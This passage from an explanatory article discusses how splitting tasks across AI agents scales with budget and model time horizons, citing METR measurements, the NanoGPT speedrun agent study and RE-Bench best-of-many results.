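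The gain depended on the budget. The simpler agent stopped improving as the budget grew, while the one with the controller kept improving over the range tested. With small budgets, the controller could use up calls that the workers needed. Dahal and colleagues note that the same number of calls can take different amounts of compute, since some calls are much longer than others.

### How much splitting longer-working models still need

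Splitting a task can help for reasons other than input length. The 2025 RLM paper also reports tests of GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems with many interdependent parts. A single call solved 38.7% of them, an RLM solved 50.6%, and an RLM given written advice on how to split the problems solved 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the RLM without advice solved only 5.6%, compared with 26.0% for the single call. So splitting could still help a strong model on these problems, but the results depended heavily on how the problems were split.

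As models become able to do longer tasks alone, each leaf can cover more work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered some recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

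Suppose a project would take a person 1,000 hours and divides cleanly into parts. If each leaf subtask is as long as the model's horizon, GPT-5 would need about 280 leaves and a model with a 16-hour horizon would need 63. In a tree where each task splits into three, the longer horizon removes between one and two levels.

However, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and a tree needs much more reliable leaves. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Dividing the same project into tasks of that length gives about 4,300 leaves, and around 43 of them go wrong unless something catches the errors. Checking or voting would allow longer leaves but require more calls for each.

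A longer horizon also doesn't change how fast the tree grows with difficulty. Under the one-step-easier recurrence, a model that can handle three more steps by itself shrinks the tree to an eighth of its size, but a question three steps harder brings it back to its original size.

Another option is to let one agent keep working instead of splitting the task. In July 2026, METR studied how far this helps on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six models as agents, spending up to $10,000 on a run over five days, and tried to estimate each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people would achieve more for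 the same money.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. The newer models kept improving as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling added roughly the same amount. If that pattern holds, going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds only about as much as going from $500 to $1,000.

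These dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments on rented processors made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and model calls were the smaller part. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower the cost without raising the maximum improvement much. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. A tree of workers that all tried similar changes would probably reach the same limit.

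Extra spending may help more on other tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, an informal post by METR staff, joelbkr argues that many benchmarks stop agents too early. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, scores from single attempts leveled off, but taking the best of many short attempts kept raising the score. This works because the agents can see their scores and keep the best result, which open-ended questions don't allow. joelbkr suggests that large software projects that split into parts also benefit from more spending, but says METR doesn't yet know the limits.
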